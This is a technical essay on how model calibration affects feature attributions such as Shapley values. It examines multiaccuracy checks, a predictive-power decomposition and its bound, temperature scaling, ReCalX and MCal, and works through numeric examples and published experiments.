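For all the attributions to describe real frequencies, this condition must hold for every set S. When S contains all the features, it requires f(X) = P(Y = 1 | X), and the conditions for smaller sets then follow. Those conditions are still worth stating separately because they are the ones we can test with data. With continuous features, each complete input may occur only once, and a single label of 0 or 1 can't confirm a probability of 0.7.

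The same condition applies to regression, where Y is the quantity to be predicted, such as a price or temperature. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) defines calibration for labels anywhere between 0 and 1 and describes calibrated models as unbiased given their own predictions. A model that predicts the average price for every house is therefore also calibrated, and has zero attributions. Regression has a practical advantage when prices vary little among similar houses, because a single sale is then informative about a prediction, whereas checking a probability takes many 0/1 labels.

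Kelen and colleagues extend their theory to classification by replacing the target with the model's own output, because the true probabilities are generally unobservable. Any output is its own expected value given all the features, so the theory applies to every classifier. But the theory no longer involves the labels, so it can't show whether the model's probabilities are right.

### Three checks

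The table lists three checks for probability attributions and what each can detect.

| Check | Form of v(S) | What a failure can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base term equals the class frequency | Conditional or marginal | Predictions that are too high or too low overall | Errors that cancel over the population |
| v(S) equals the class frequency among cases with the same values of S | Conditional | Predictions that are wrong for a particular group | Errors in groups too small to test |
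| Each feature's attributions average to zero over the data | Conditional or marginal | A faulty calculation or unsuitable reference data | Every error in the model's probabilities |

The base term, the value of v when no features are known, is the average prediction, so it should equal the class frequency. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) calls this property accuracy in expectation. All five models in the previous table have it, since their predictions average to 0.4.

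Comparing the base term with the real class frequency is useful when developers have changed the class balance of the training data, because it reveals the resulting error. Suppose a class makes up 10% of real cases, and developers copy those cases until they make up 50% of the training data. This multiplies the odds by 9, so an otherwise perfect model has log-odds that are 2.2 too high for every case. This constant cancels out of the log-odds attributions but not the probability attributions. With the other features at the baseline, a feature that lowers the log-odds by 2 lowers the probability by 0.085 in the real population, from 0.10 to 0.015. In the rebalanced model, it lowers the probability by 0.381, from 0.50 to 0.12.

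A ranking of features might change little even when calibration is poor. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) reports a test on a credit dataset with 48 features. Adding synthetic cases of the rarer class spoiled the model's calibration, but its ranking of features by average absolute attribution on probability had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from a model trained on the original data. The paper concludes that resampling damaged the probability scale and left what the model had learned largely intact. This is plausible for that dataset, the only one tested, but a rank correlation does not measure whether individual attributions have the right size.

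The second check compares v(S) with the class frequency among cases that share the features in S. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) describes two related standards from fairness research. A model is multiaccurate if its predictions are approximately unbiased in every group on a chosen list, and multicalibrated if they are also calibrated within each group. For v(S) on the probability scale, multiaccuracy is enough if the list includes the groups defined by the features in S, because v(S) depends only on a group's average prediction.

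In the lending example, half of the applicants with a new job default. For this group, the average prediction is 0.40 for both the constant model and the payment-only model, and 0.35 for the model with the reversed job effect. All three fail the check although they are calibrated. The model with an added interaction passes the check for each fact alone and fails only for both facts together. Ordinary calibration detects that error sooner, because applicants with a predicted risk of 0.4 default 50% of the time.

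*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* measures a group's error as an average over the whole population, counting cases outside the group as zero. If a group contains 1% of cases and the model is wrong by 0.3 on average within it, the measured error is only 0.003. The model can then pass at a tolerance of 0.01 even though v(S) for that group is far from the real frequency. Dividing the measured error by the group's share of the population gives the average error within the group, which is the error to use when checking an attribution.

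The main obstacle is the number of groups. Estimating a frequency near 50% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 400 cases. Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million combinations, so testing all of them would take at least 400 million cases. Testing only small sets leaves most of the attribution unchecked. The Shapley formula gives the same total weight to each size of S, from 0 to 19 features. Confirming that v is correct for every set of up to two features therefore verifies only the terms where S has zero or one feature, which have 10% of the weight.

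*Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) proposes a single statistic for the distance from perfect calibration across several subpopulations. This helps to compare models, but someone checking an attribution still needs to know which groups are miscalibrated. The test should also use held-out data, because a model can match the class frequency on its training data and still give poor probabilities for new cases. For example, the average probability predicted by an unpenalized logistic regression with a constant term exactly equals the class frequency in its training data, both overall and for each value of a yes-or-no feature in the model.

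Kelen and colleagues prove that conditional Shapley values average to zero over the data. For any S, the average of v(S) over all cases equals the overall average of f, by the law of total expectation. The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) therefore averages to zero, and so does the Shapley value of feature i. The proof doesn't use labels, so the result holds whether or not the model is calibrated, and it holds for all five lending models.

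Marginal Shapley values also average to zero if the reference data are the same as the cases explained. Each value is an average of attributions with fixed baselines, and swapping the input with the baseline reverses the sign of every attribution. The average over all pairs of cases includes each pair in both directions, so the attributions cancel. The same argument works for Integrated Gradients, because the swap reverses the direction of the path between input and baseline. An average clearly different from zero may come from a bug, a poor estimate of the conditional distribution, or reference data from a different population. If all cases share one fixed baseline, the average need not be zero.

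Even if every v(S) matches the observed frequencies, these checks don't show that the Shapley value is the right way to divide the total. Another formula could use the same frequencies to divide the total differently and still pass the first two checks, since neither uses the attributions.

### Predictive power and calibration error

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, connect calibration with attribution in another way. They study methods that keep the features in a set S and alter the others, for instance by replacing pixels with black. Let f_S(X) be the model's prediction for the altered input. The predictive power of S is how much lower the average log-loss is for f_S(X) than for the model's prediction when every feature is altered.

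Their first theorem splits predictive power into three parts:

predictive power of S = D(P_Y ‖ f_∅) + I(f_S(X); Y) − CE(f_S).

- The first term is the baseline bias. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the overall class frequencies P_Y to the prediction with every feature altered, which measures the extra log-loss from predicting f_∅ instead of P_Y.
- The second term is the mutual information between the restricted prediction and the label, or how much the prediction reduces uncertainty about the label.
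- The third term is the calibration error. Among cases with the same restricted prediction, it takes the divergence between the actual class frequencies and that prediction, and averages the result over all cases.

The proof splits average log-loss into the calibration error and the uncertainty about the label that remains once the prediction is known. This remaining uncertainty is the original uncertainty minus the mutual information. When every feature is altered, the loss is the original uncertainty plus the baseline bias. Subtracting one loss from the other gives the theorem. *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* describes the corresponding split for a wider class of losses and supplies the estimator that Decker and colleagues use to measure calibration error.

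The lending example shows how large the terms can be. Suppose the model predicts 0.4 without any features, so there is no baseline bias. If it is then given data on missed payments and predicts the correct 0.2 or 0.6, the predictive power is 0.086, all of it mutual information. If it instead predicts 0.05 or 0.9, the mutual information is the same, because the two groups are still distinguishable. But the calibration error is 0.226, so the predictive power is −0.139, which means that an informative feature has made the predictions worse.

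Baseline bias has the opposite effect. If the model predicts 0.7 with no features revealed, the first term is 0.192. A feature unrelated to default would then have a predictive power of 0.192 if revealing it brought the prediction back to 0.4. The formula also assumes that f_∅ is the same for every case. This is true if black pixels replace the whole photograph. But blurred photographs still differ from each other, so the prediction for a fully blurred image can contain information about the label, and the first term would then need a correction.

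The corollary follows because, if the model is calibrated under every alteration, the first and third terms are zero and predictive power equals I(f_S(X); Y). Calibration under every alteration is stricter than ordinary calibration. Suppose we compute the restricted predictions by averaging over the unknown fact in the model with the reversed job effect. The prediction for applicants with a new job is then 0.35, although 50% of them default, so this model is not calibrated under every alteration.

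But the corollary concerns the information in the model's predictions, which can be less than the information in the features. The constant model is calibrated for every set and has zero predictive power. The payment-only model is also calibrated for every set, and new jobs have no predictive power in it, although knowing about a new job alone provides 0.021 of information about default. Calibration under every alteration is therefore weaker than the condition that v(S) equals P(Y = 1 | X_S), because it groups cases by their restricted predictions, not by the features themselves.

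### The bound on a single explanation

Predictive power describes a whole dataset. Decker and colleagues point out that nobody can measure calibration for one case, but they also give a bound for individual explanations. Let φ be the attributions for an input, φ* the attributions if the model were perfectly calibrated under every alteration, d the number of features, and CE_max the largest calibration error for any set S. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

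(1/d) Σ (φᵢ − φᵢ*)² ≤ 2 CE_max + √(8 log(1/δ)).

They conclude that poor calibration under alterations can distort local explanations, and that calibrating the model only on unaltered inputs is not enough. This is reasonable, but the bound gives it little support. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the second term is about 4.9, even if the calibration error is zero. A Shapley value for a probability is an average of differences between probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. Two such values can differ by at most 2, so the square of their difference is at most 4. The bound therefore holds for any two sets of probability attributions, whatever the calibration.

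Lowering the confidence doesn't make the bound much more useful. The second term falls below 4 only when the confidence is below about 86%. It falls to 1 when the confidence is about 12%, but a mean squared difference of 1 is still very large for probabilities. The bound also stays positive when CE_max is zero, although φ and φ* are then identical by definition. *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of the work, contains the same bound.

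The second term is exactly what Hoeffding's inequality gives for a single draw of a quantity between 0 and 4. The inequality is useful for averages of many draws because the uncertainty shrinks as the number of draws grows, but an explanation of one input is a single draw, so its uncertainty does not shrink in this way.

A more useful bound applies to the average over inputs and has only the first term. For each set S, let e(S) be the restricted prediction for the class minus the frequency of that class among cases with the same restricted prediction. The proof for Shapley values has three steps.

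1. Pinsker's inequality, which relates differences in probability to Kullback–Leibler divergence, shows that the average of e(S)² is at most CE(f_S)/2.
2. The error in a Shapley value is a weighted average of the differences e(S ∪ {i}) − e(S), with weights that sum to 1. Its square is therefore at most the same weighted average of the squared differences.
3. Each squared difference is at most 2e(S ∪ {i})² + 2e(S)², which averages to at most 2 CE_max.

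The mean squared difference between φ and φ* over inputs is at most 2 CE_max. If CE_max is 0.005, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.1. For a single randomly drawn input, Markov's inequality bounds the squared difference by 40 CE_max with at least 95% probability, and this bound is zero when the calibration error is zero.

These bounds are informative only for well-calibrated models. On four tabular datasets, Decker and colleagues measured the calibration error of two kinds of network at different levels of alteration. Before recalibration, the largest error for each network ranged from 0.012 to 0.863, and errors for particular sets of features may have been larger. Even 0.012 allows a typical error of about 0.15 in each attribution, and 0.863 allows any error at all. The real errors may be smaller than these bounds, so experiments are needed to show whether recalibration improves explanations.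 φ* also describes only the calibrated model. For the payment-only model, φ and φ* are equal, and both give the new job an attribution of zero.

### The three-feature example after temperature scaling

Recalibrating by temperature scaling divides the log-odds z by T, so by linearity it also divides every log-odds attribution by T. The attributions therefore keep their order and proportions. Platt scaling, which replaces z with az + b, multiplies the log-odds attributions by a, and b cancels. Probability attributions follow no such rule, because the sigmoid is nonlinear.

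If held-out data give T = 2 for the earlier three-feature model z = 1 + 2x₁ − 1.8x₂ + 4x₃, the log-odds become 0.5 + x₁ − 0.9x₂ + 2x₃. With the same baseline (0, 0, 0) and input (1, 1, 1), the baseline probability falls from 0.731 to 0.622 and the input probability from 0.995 to 0.931.

| Shapley values | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, T = 1 | 2 | −1.8 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Log-odds, T = 2 | 1 | −0.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
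| Probability, T = 1 | 0.162 | −0.178 | 0.279 | 0.263 |
| Probability, T = 2 | 0.146 | −0.131 | 0.293 | 0.308 |
| Log-probability, T = 1 | 0.252 | −0.329 | 0.385 | 0.308 |
| Log-probability, T = 2 | 0.216 | −0.217 | 0.404 | 0.402 |

On the probability scale, x₂ has the larger effect before recalibration and x₁ has the larger effect afterwards, as it does on log-odds. Their order reverses at a temperature of about 1.26. On the log-probability scale, x₂ still has a very slightly larger effect than x₁ at T = 2.

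After recalibration, the sum of the probability attributions rises from 0.263 to 0.308, even though the model is less confident, because the baseline probability falls further than the probability for the input. The attribution of x₃ also rises, from 0.279 to 0.293. Recalibrating an overconfident model therefore doesn't always shrink its probability attributions.

In the earlier version of their work, Decker and colleagues argue that temperature scaling preserves the behaviour they want to explain, because the predicted class stays the same. Scaling does preserve the decision, but not the probability or the order of the features' importance for that probability. Completeness holds at both temperatures, so it gives no reason to prefer either row. Held-out labels do give a reason to prefer the probabilities at T = 2, and thus the total of 0.308. They support the division of that total between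 x₁ and x₂ only if the recalibrated model also matches the frequencies in the groups that the Shapley calculation uses.

Using several temperatures also affects the axioms, because revealing a feature the model ignores can change the probability. Decker and colleagues propose ReCalX, which chooses the temperature according to the fraction of features altered. Suppose a model has z = 2x₁ and ignores x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Let T be 1 when both features are known and 2 when only one is. With only x₁ known, the probability is σ(1) = 0.731. Revealing x₂ leaves z unchanged but lowers the temperature, so the probability rises to σ(2) = 0.881. Revealing x₂ first leaves the probability at 0.5.

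The Shapley values are then 0.306 for x₁ and 0.075 for x₂. They satisfy completeness, but they give credit to x₂, which the model never uses, so the dummy axiom fails for the original model. Fitting a separate temperature to each set of features would avoid this, because adding x₂ doesn't change the model's outputs and so wouldn't change the best temperature. With many features, however, there are far too many sets to fit a temperature to each.

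## Experiments on recalibrated classifiers

Recalibrating the three-feature model changed which of two features had the larger effect on the probability. For a network with thousands of input pixels and a hundred classes, the practical way to see the effect of recalibration is to compare attributions from before and after it. Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022) did this for five image classifiers in *Calibrate to Interpret*.

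They recalibrated each network in two ways, with temperature scaling and with Dirichlet calibration. Dirichlet calibration multiplies the list of log-probabilities by a fitted matrix, adds a fitted constant for each class and applies softmax again. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change the predicted class. The table gives the expected calibration error, the average gap between the network's confidence in its predicted class and how often that prediction is right.

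| Network and images | Accuracy | Error before | After temperature scaling | After Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, food | 45% | 0.200 | 0.030 | 0.063 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 68% | 0.200 | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 64% | 0.148 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| ResNet50, food | 82% | 0.080 | 0.032 | 0.046 |
| EfficientNet-B0, birds | 80% | 0.071 | 0.023 | 0.009 |

For each dataset, they computed heatmaps for 2,500 images not used for recalibration. Two of their four methods, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, use gradients. The other two only run the network on altered images. RISE hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and averages the masks, weighting each mask by the probability the network assigns to the masked image. Meaningful Perturbation searches for a small, smooth mask that lowers the probability as much as possible.

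Scafarto and colleagues used a similarity index based on human perception to compare the heatmaps. All four methods gave different maps after recalibration, but those from RISE and Meaningful Perturbation changed most. The researchers left out Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT because recalibration had little effect on them in early experiments. Including them would have made the contrast between the two families larger.

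### Why the gradient maps changed little

Temperature scaling changes only the common factor and the weights of the other classes in the formula given earlier for a class probability's gradient. Scafarto and colleagues rescaled every heatmap to run from 0 to 1, which removes the common factor, so only the change in weights could affect the plain gradient's heatmap. With two classes, there is only one other class to weight, so the heatmap would not have changed.

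Meaningful Perturbation is more sensitive to recalibration because it minimises the sum of the class probability and a penalty for the hidden area. Suppose that hiding a region lowers the log-odds from 4.6 to 3.6. The probability falls by 0.017 at T = 1 and by 0.051 at T = 2. If the penalty for hiding the region is 0.03, hiding it lowers the total only at T = 2. Recalibration therefore acts partly like a smaller penalty. Scafarto and colleagues did not tune the search settings, so tuning the penalty for the original network might have produced some of the improvement they found.

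### Deletion tests on a changed scale

To judge whether the new maps were better, they ran deletion tests, replacing the top-ranked pixels with blurred patches and measuring the area under the curve of the falling probability. A smaller area means the network relies more on the top-ranked pixels. Recalibration made the area smaller for RISE and Meaningful Perturbation and had little effect on the gradient methods.

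These curves plot the recalibrated probabilities directly. An uncalibrated network usually starts from a higher confidence, so Scafarto and colleagues divided each curve by its starting value. This makes the curves start at the same height, but it does not make the rest of them comparable. Suppose two networks differ only in temperature and we remove the same pixels from both, so that the original log-odds go from 6 to 3 to 0. The normalised area falls from 0.85 at T = 1 to 0.81 at T = 2, which looks like an improvement even though the order of the pixels is the same. If the original log-odds go from 4 to 0 to −4 instead, the area rises from 0.51 to 0.57.

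As a control, Scafarto and colleagues applied the same random maps to both versions of each network and got similar curves. This is reassuring, but the effect of temperature depends on the curve's shape, and good maps produce steeper curves than random ones. A stricter test would score the old and new maps on both versions of the network. If the new map scored better on both, the improvement could not come from the scale.

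They also varied the temperature for two networks on CIFAR-100. The area for Meaningful Perturbation was smallest at the temperature that calibrated the network, and it grew as the temperature moved away from that value in either direction. A simple shift in the penalty would not obviously put the minimum there, so this is their best evidence that calibration itself matters. But at each temperature, the same rescaled network was again used to produce both the map and the probabilities that scored it.

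Some of their other tests did not use the probabilities as a score. After recalibration, the maps from Meaningful Perturbation had fewer scattered spots. They also changed much less when the researchers tested 150 images against 40 slightly noisy copies of each. Both results make the maps easier to use, although a smooth and stable map can still highlight the wrong pixels.

Scafarto and colleagues suggest that an attribution method should respond to calibration, and that this could serve as a sanity check. Attributions of the log-odds seem to fail this check, because temperature scaling only divides them all by the temperature T. They are still correct for the log-odds, so the failure would come from the choice of output rather than a fault in the method.

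### One temperature for each share of replaced features

Scafarto and colleagues calibrated their networks on ordinary images, but perturbation methods mostly run a network on damaged ones. A temperature that suits whole photographs may not suit those with half their pixels missing. Decker and colleagues, whose theorems on predictive power were discussed in the previous section, designed ReCalX to address this problem.

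1. Divide the possible shares of replaced features into ten equal ranges, from 0–10% to 90–100%.
2. For each range, take labelled validation cases and replace randomly chosen features in each, so that the share replaced falls within the range.
3. Find the temperature that makes the correct labels of these altered cases most probable.
4. When computing an explanation, divide the logits of each altered input by the temperature for its range.

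In the experiments, altering each of 200 validation cases ten times gave 2,000 altered cases per range. A few hundred validation cases were enough to get most of the possible improvement, and using more than ten ranges helped only slightly.

They then measured calibration error on at least 5,000 new cases, using the Kullback–Leibler version from their theorem. The table shows the largest error across all levels of replacement. "One temperature" is ordinary temperature scaling, fitted on unaltered inputs. ViT is a transformer image classifier, and the last two rows are networks for tabular data.

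| Network and data | Replacement | Uncorrected | One temperature | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet | Zeros | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| ViT, ImageNet | Blur | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Zeros | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| Multilayer perceptron, Credit | Means | 0.476 | 0.596 | 0.053 |
| Tabular ResNet, Credit | Means | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.077 |

Ordinary temperature scaling increased the largest error for ViT under both kinds of replacement, and in seven of the eight tabular cases. This can happen when a network is underconfident on whole inputs and overconfident on damaged ones. The best temperature for whole inputs is then below 1, which makes the network even more confident on the damaged ones. For the other three image networks, ordinary scaling reduced the error, but ReCalX reduced it much further.

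The improvement for ViT also tightens the average bound derived in the previous section. The bound on the typical error of an attribution would fall from 0.72 to 0.12 if no set of pixels had a larger error than the table shows. But 0.12 is still more than the attribution most parts of a photograph can receive when dozens of them share a total below 1.

On the Credit data, ReCalX cut the tabular ResNet's average error from 0.072 to 0.037 but reduced its largest error by only 6.9%. One possible reason for the small reduction is that changing the temperature cannot move a two-class prediction across 0.5. Suppose that, with most features replaced, a network predicts a default risk of 0.7 for almost every borrower, but 40% of borrowers default. Raising the temperature would bring the predictions closer to 0.5 but never below it. Correcting the rest of the error would require adding a constant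 to the log-odds, as in Platt scaling.

### Tests that do not use the recalibrated probabilities

Scafarto and colleagues wanted to retrain the networks instead of using deletion scores, but this required too much computation. Decker and colleagues retrained networks for tabular data, where networks are small. They computed Shapley values for 1,000 cases and averaged them to rank the features. Then they removed the top features from the dataset, trained new networks from three random starts and measured how much the loss rose. On the electricity data, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33% with the ReCalX ranking and by 24% with the original one. In the four datasets they plot, the ReCalX ranking led to the higher loss wherever the two rankings differed.

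The new networks never use the temperatures from ReCalX, so this result can't come from a change in the probability scale. But the test measures how useful a feature is for predicting the label, which can differ from how much the original network used it. If a network at the clinic that records every fever twice uses only the nurse's entry, removing that entry and retraining wouldn't hurt performance, because the new network could use the doctor's entry instead. A correct attribution to the nurse's entry would look like a mistake. ReCalX also has an advantage in this test because it fits its temperatures to the labels. The result is good evidence that ReCalX helps to select features, and weaker evidence that it describes the original network more accurately.

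*The Hidden Cost of Resampling* found that worsening a model's calibration hardly changed the ranking, and infers that a single increasing correction could repair the probabilities without changing what the model had learned. That experiment used boosted trees and a SHAP routine that follows the trees' own branches when a feature is missing, so the model never processed artificial inputs. ReCalX corrects errors on artificial inputs, which may be why it had more to change.

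In an earlier version of their work, Decker and colleagues compared attributions with the parts of 200 photographs that people had marked as important. With Shapley values, the rank correlation rose after recalibration from 0.164 to 0.240 for a DenseNet and from 0.126 to 0.172 for ViT. The gains were smaller with LIME, such as from 0.193 to 0.210 for the DenseNet. The attributions also fell slightly more often inside the box drawn around the labelled object. These tests also don't depend on the probability scale, but they score a method by how well it agrees with people. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a correct heatmap would highlight the water and score badly.

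Explanations also became more stable under tiny changes to the image. Decker and colleagues tested four image networks with three attribution methods and two kinds of replacement. The average change fell in every combination, for example from 1.498 to 1.155 for LIME on ViT with zeros as the replacement. The largest change also fell, though in one case only from 0.777 to 0.776. Stability is desirable but not sufficient, because attributions that were always equal would be perfectly stable but useless as explanations.

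### Missingness bias

A damaged image can also push a network towards a particular class, whatever the network's confidence. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly labels as a tumour. When irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out and the tumour is left visible, the network's prediction changes to "healthy". A perturbation method would then attribute the diagnosis to those irrelevant parts. Researchers call this distortion missingness bias.

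Sridhar and colleagues measure this bias by counting how often the network chooses each class for complete inputs and for inputs with randomly hidden features, then computing the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of frequencies. If a network classifies half of the complete scans as tumours but only 20% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.19. Because the measure compares only totals, errors in opposite directions cancel. A network that guessed at random on masked scans would have a bias of zero if it guessed each class as often as it chose that class for complete scans.

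Their correction, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and replaces its logits z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b is a list of constants, one per class. They fit both on pairs of complete and masked inputs, so that the corrected prediction for the masked input matches the class the network chose for the complete one. This needs no labels, and each fit took at most five seconds. Like ReCalX, the full version uses a separate correction for each fraction of masked features.

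Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical datasets of images, text and tabular data. The table shows results for three of them, with the bias averaged over different proportions of hidden features. The brain-scan figures come from an earlier draft of *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Retrained on masked inputs | MCal |
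|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.116 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.165 | 0.0267 | 0.0088 |
| Breast cancer (tabular) | 0.102 | 0.102 | 0.0057 | 0.00002 |

MCal removed most of the bias in all three and beat retraining in two. The comparison with retraining slightly favours MCal, which used a separate correction for each share of hidden features, while a single retrained model covered all of them. With a single correction, MCal usually did worse than retraining. Temperature scaling cannot change the measured bias, because it never changes the predicted class and the measure counts only predicted classes. The small differences between the uncorrected and temperature-scaled columns must have another cause, such as different random masks.

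Sridhar and colleagues infer that missingness bias is often a superficial fault in the network's outputs rather than a flaw in what it has learned. The large reductions support this for the networks they tested. They acknowledge that other kinds of model may be harder to correct, and warn that W can overfit when there are many classes.

They also tested LIME and SHAP explanations of the brain scans. After correction, keeping only the top-ranked parts of a scan preserved more of the original confidence, which they count as a better ranking. Removing those parts lowered the confidence less than before, which they count as a more robust network. Scafarto and colleagues would count the second result against the explanations, since in their deletion test, removing a good map's top pixels causes a large drop. Both results could also follow from the correction itself. MCal trains the network's output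 to stay the same when parts are missing, so the confidence should fall less whichever parts one removes. Comparing the corrected network's ranking with a random one on the same network would separate the effect of the ranking from that of the correction.

### Whether the explanation is still about the original model

Both methods change the value function. With ReCalX, the attributions compare outputs from differently scaled versions of the network. Decker and colleagues recognise the concern that a correction could distort the model they set out to explain. They answer that, for every set S, the recalibrated prediction has the same mutual information with the label as the original prediction, because anyone who knows the temperature can undo the scaling. The order of the classes also stays the same.

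This is a good answer for predictive power, which equals that mutual information when the model is calibrated, but it is too weak for explaining a single prediction. In a two-class model, replacing the probability p of "yes" with 1 − p would also preserve all the information, but it would reverse the sign of every attribution. Preserving the order of the classes rules out this example, but it still only restricts the predictions for each set S separately, while an attribution depends on differences between the predictions for different sets.

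The three-feature model z = 1 + 2x₁ − 1.8x₂ + 4x₃ shows how much this can matter. The baseline is still (0, 0, 0) and the input is still (1, 1, 1). Suppose ReCalX uses temperatures of 1, 2, 3 and 4 when it replaces zero, one, two and three features.

| Shapley values | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, original | 2 | −1.8 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Log-odds, ReCalX | 1.90 | 0.32 | 2.73 | 4.95 |
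| Probability, original | 0.162 | −0.178 | 0.279 | 0.263 |
| Probability, ReCalX | 0.167 | −0.051 | 0.316 | 0.432 |

In the original model, x₂ lowers the log-odds by 1.8 regardless of the other features. Under ReCalX, x₂ gets a positive attribution on log-odds, and its negative attribution on probability shrinks by more than two thirds. Revealing x₂ still counts against the class, but revealing any feature also lowers the temperature, which makes a positive prediction more confident.

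These numbers can be defended, since a model given fewer features should produce less extreme probabilities, and ReCalX gives each feature part of the credit for the growing confidence. But they would mislead someone who wants to know whether x₂ counted for or against the prediction. Decker and colleagues explain probabilities, where the effect is milder in this example. The effect on each feature is also smaller when there are many features. With 100 features and ten ranges, the temperature changes at only nine of the 100 steps from revealing no features to revealing all of them. Each feature then gets a small amount of this credit, although the amounts for all 100 can still add up to a lot.

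MCal and ReCalX change the explained output differently. ReCalX fits its temperatures to the true labels, so that confidence matches observed frequencies, while MCal fits to the network's own choices on complete inputs. MCal's ideal corrected probability is therefore how often the original network would choose a class on the complete input, given its logits for the masked input. This is close to the similarity version of the value function from Létoffé and colleagues, and it explains the network's decision instead of its stated probability. Suppose a network labels 60% of complete scans as showing a tumour when only 50% do. With almost everything hidden, the target probability would be 60% under MCal and 50% under a correction fitted to the true labels.

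For this reason, MCal can remove missingness bias and still leave the probabilities uncalibrated. The problem is clearest for complete inputs, for which the full version of MCal also fits a correction. The network's predicted class always has the largest logit on these inputs, so scaling up all the logits always improves the fit. Multiplying them by ten turns a two-class probability of 0.6 into 0.98, which would change the total that the attributions have to add up to.

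Sridhar and colleagues prove that their fitting problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. But W and b are not unique, because adding the same amount to every corrected logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Attributions of a single corrected logit are therefore partly arbitrary here too.

None of these studies tests the axioms directly. Completeness needs no test for Shapley values, since it holds for any value function v. Linearity can fail because both methods fit their corrections to each model separately. If a lender averages the log-odds of two models, ReCalX can fit different temperatures to each model and to the average, so the attributions for the averaged model may differ from the mean of the two models' attributions. The dummy axiom can fail too, as the previous section showed for ReCalX. One could measure the size of this failure in a real network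 by adding a column of random numbers that the network ignores and checking how much attribution it receives.
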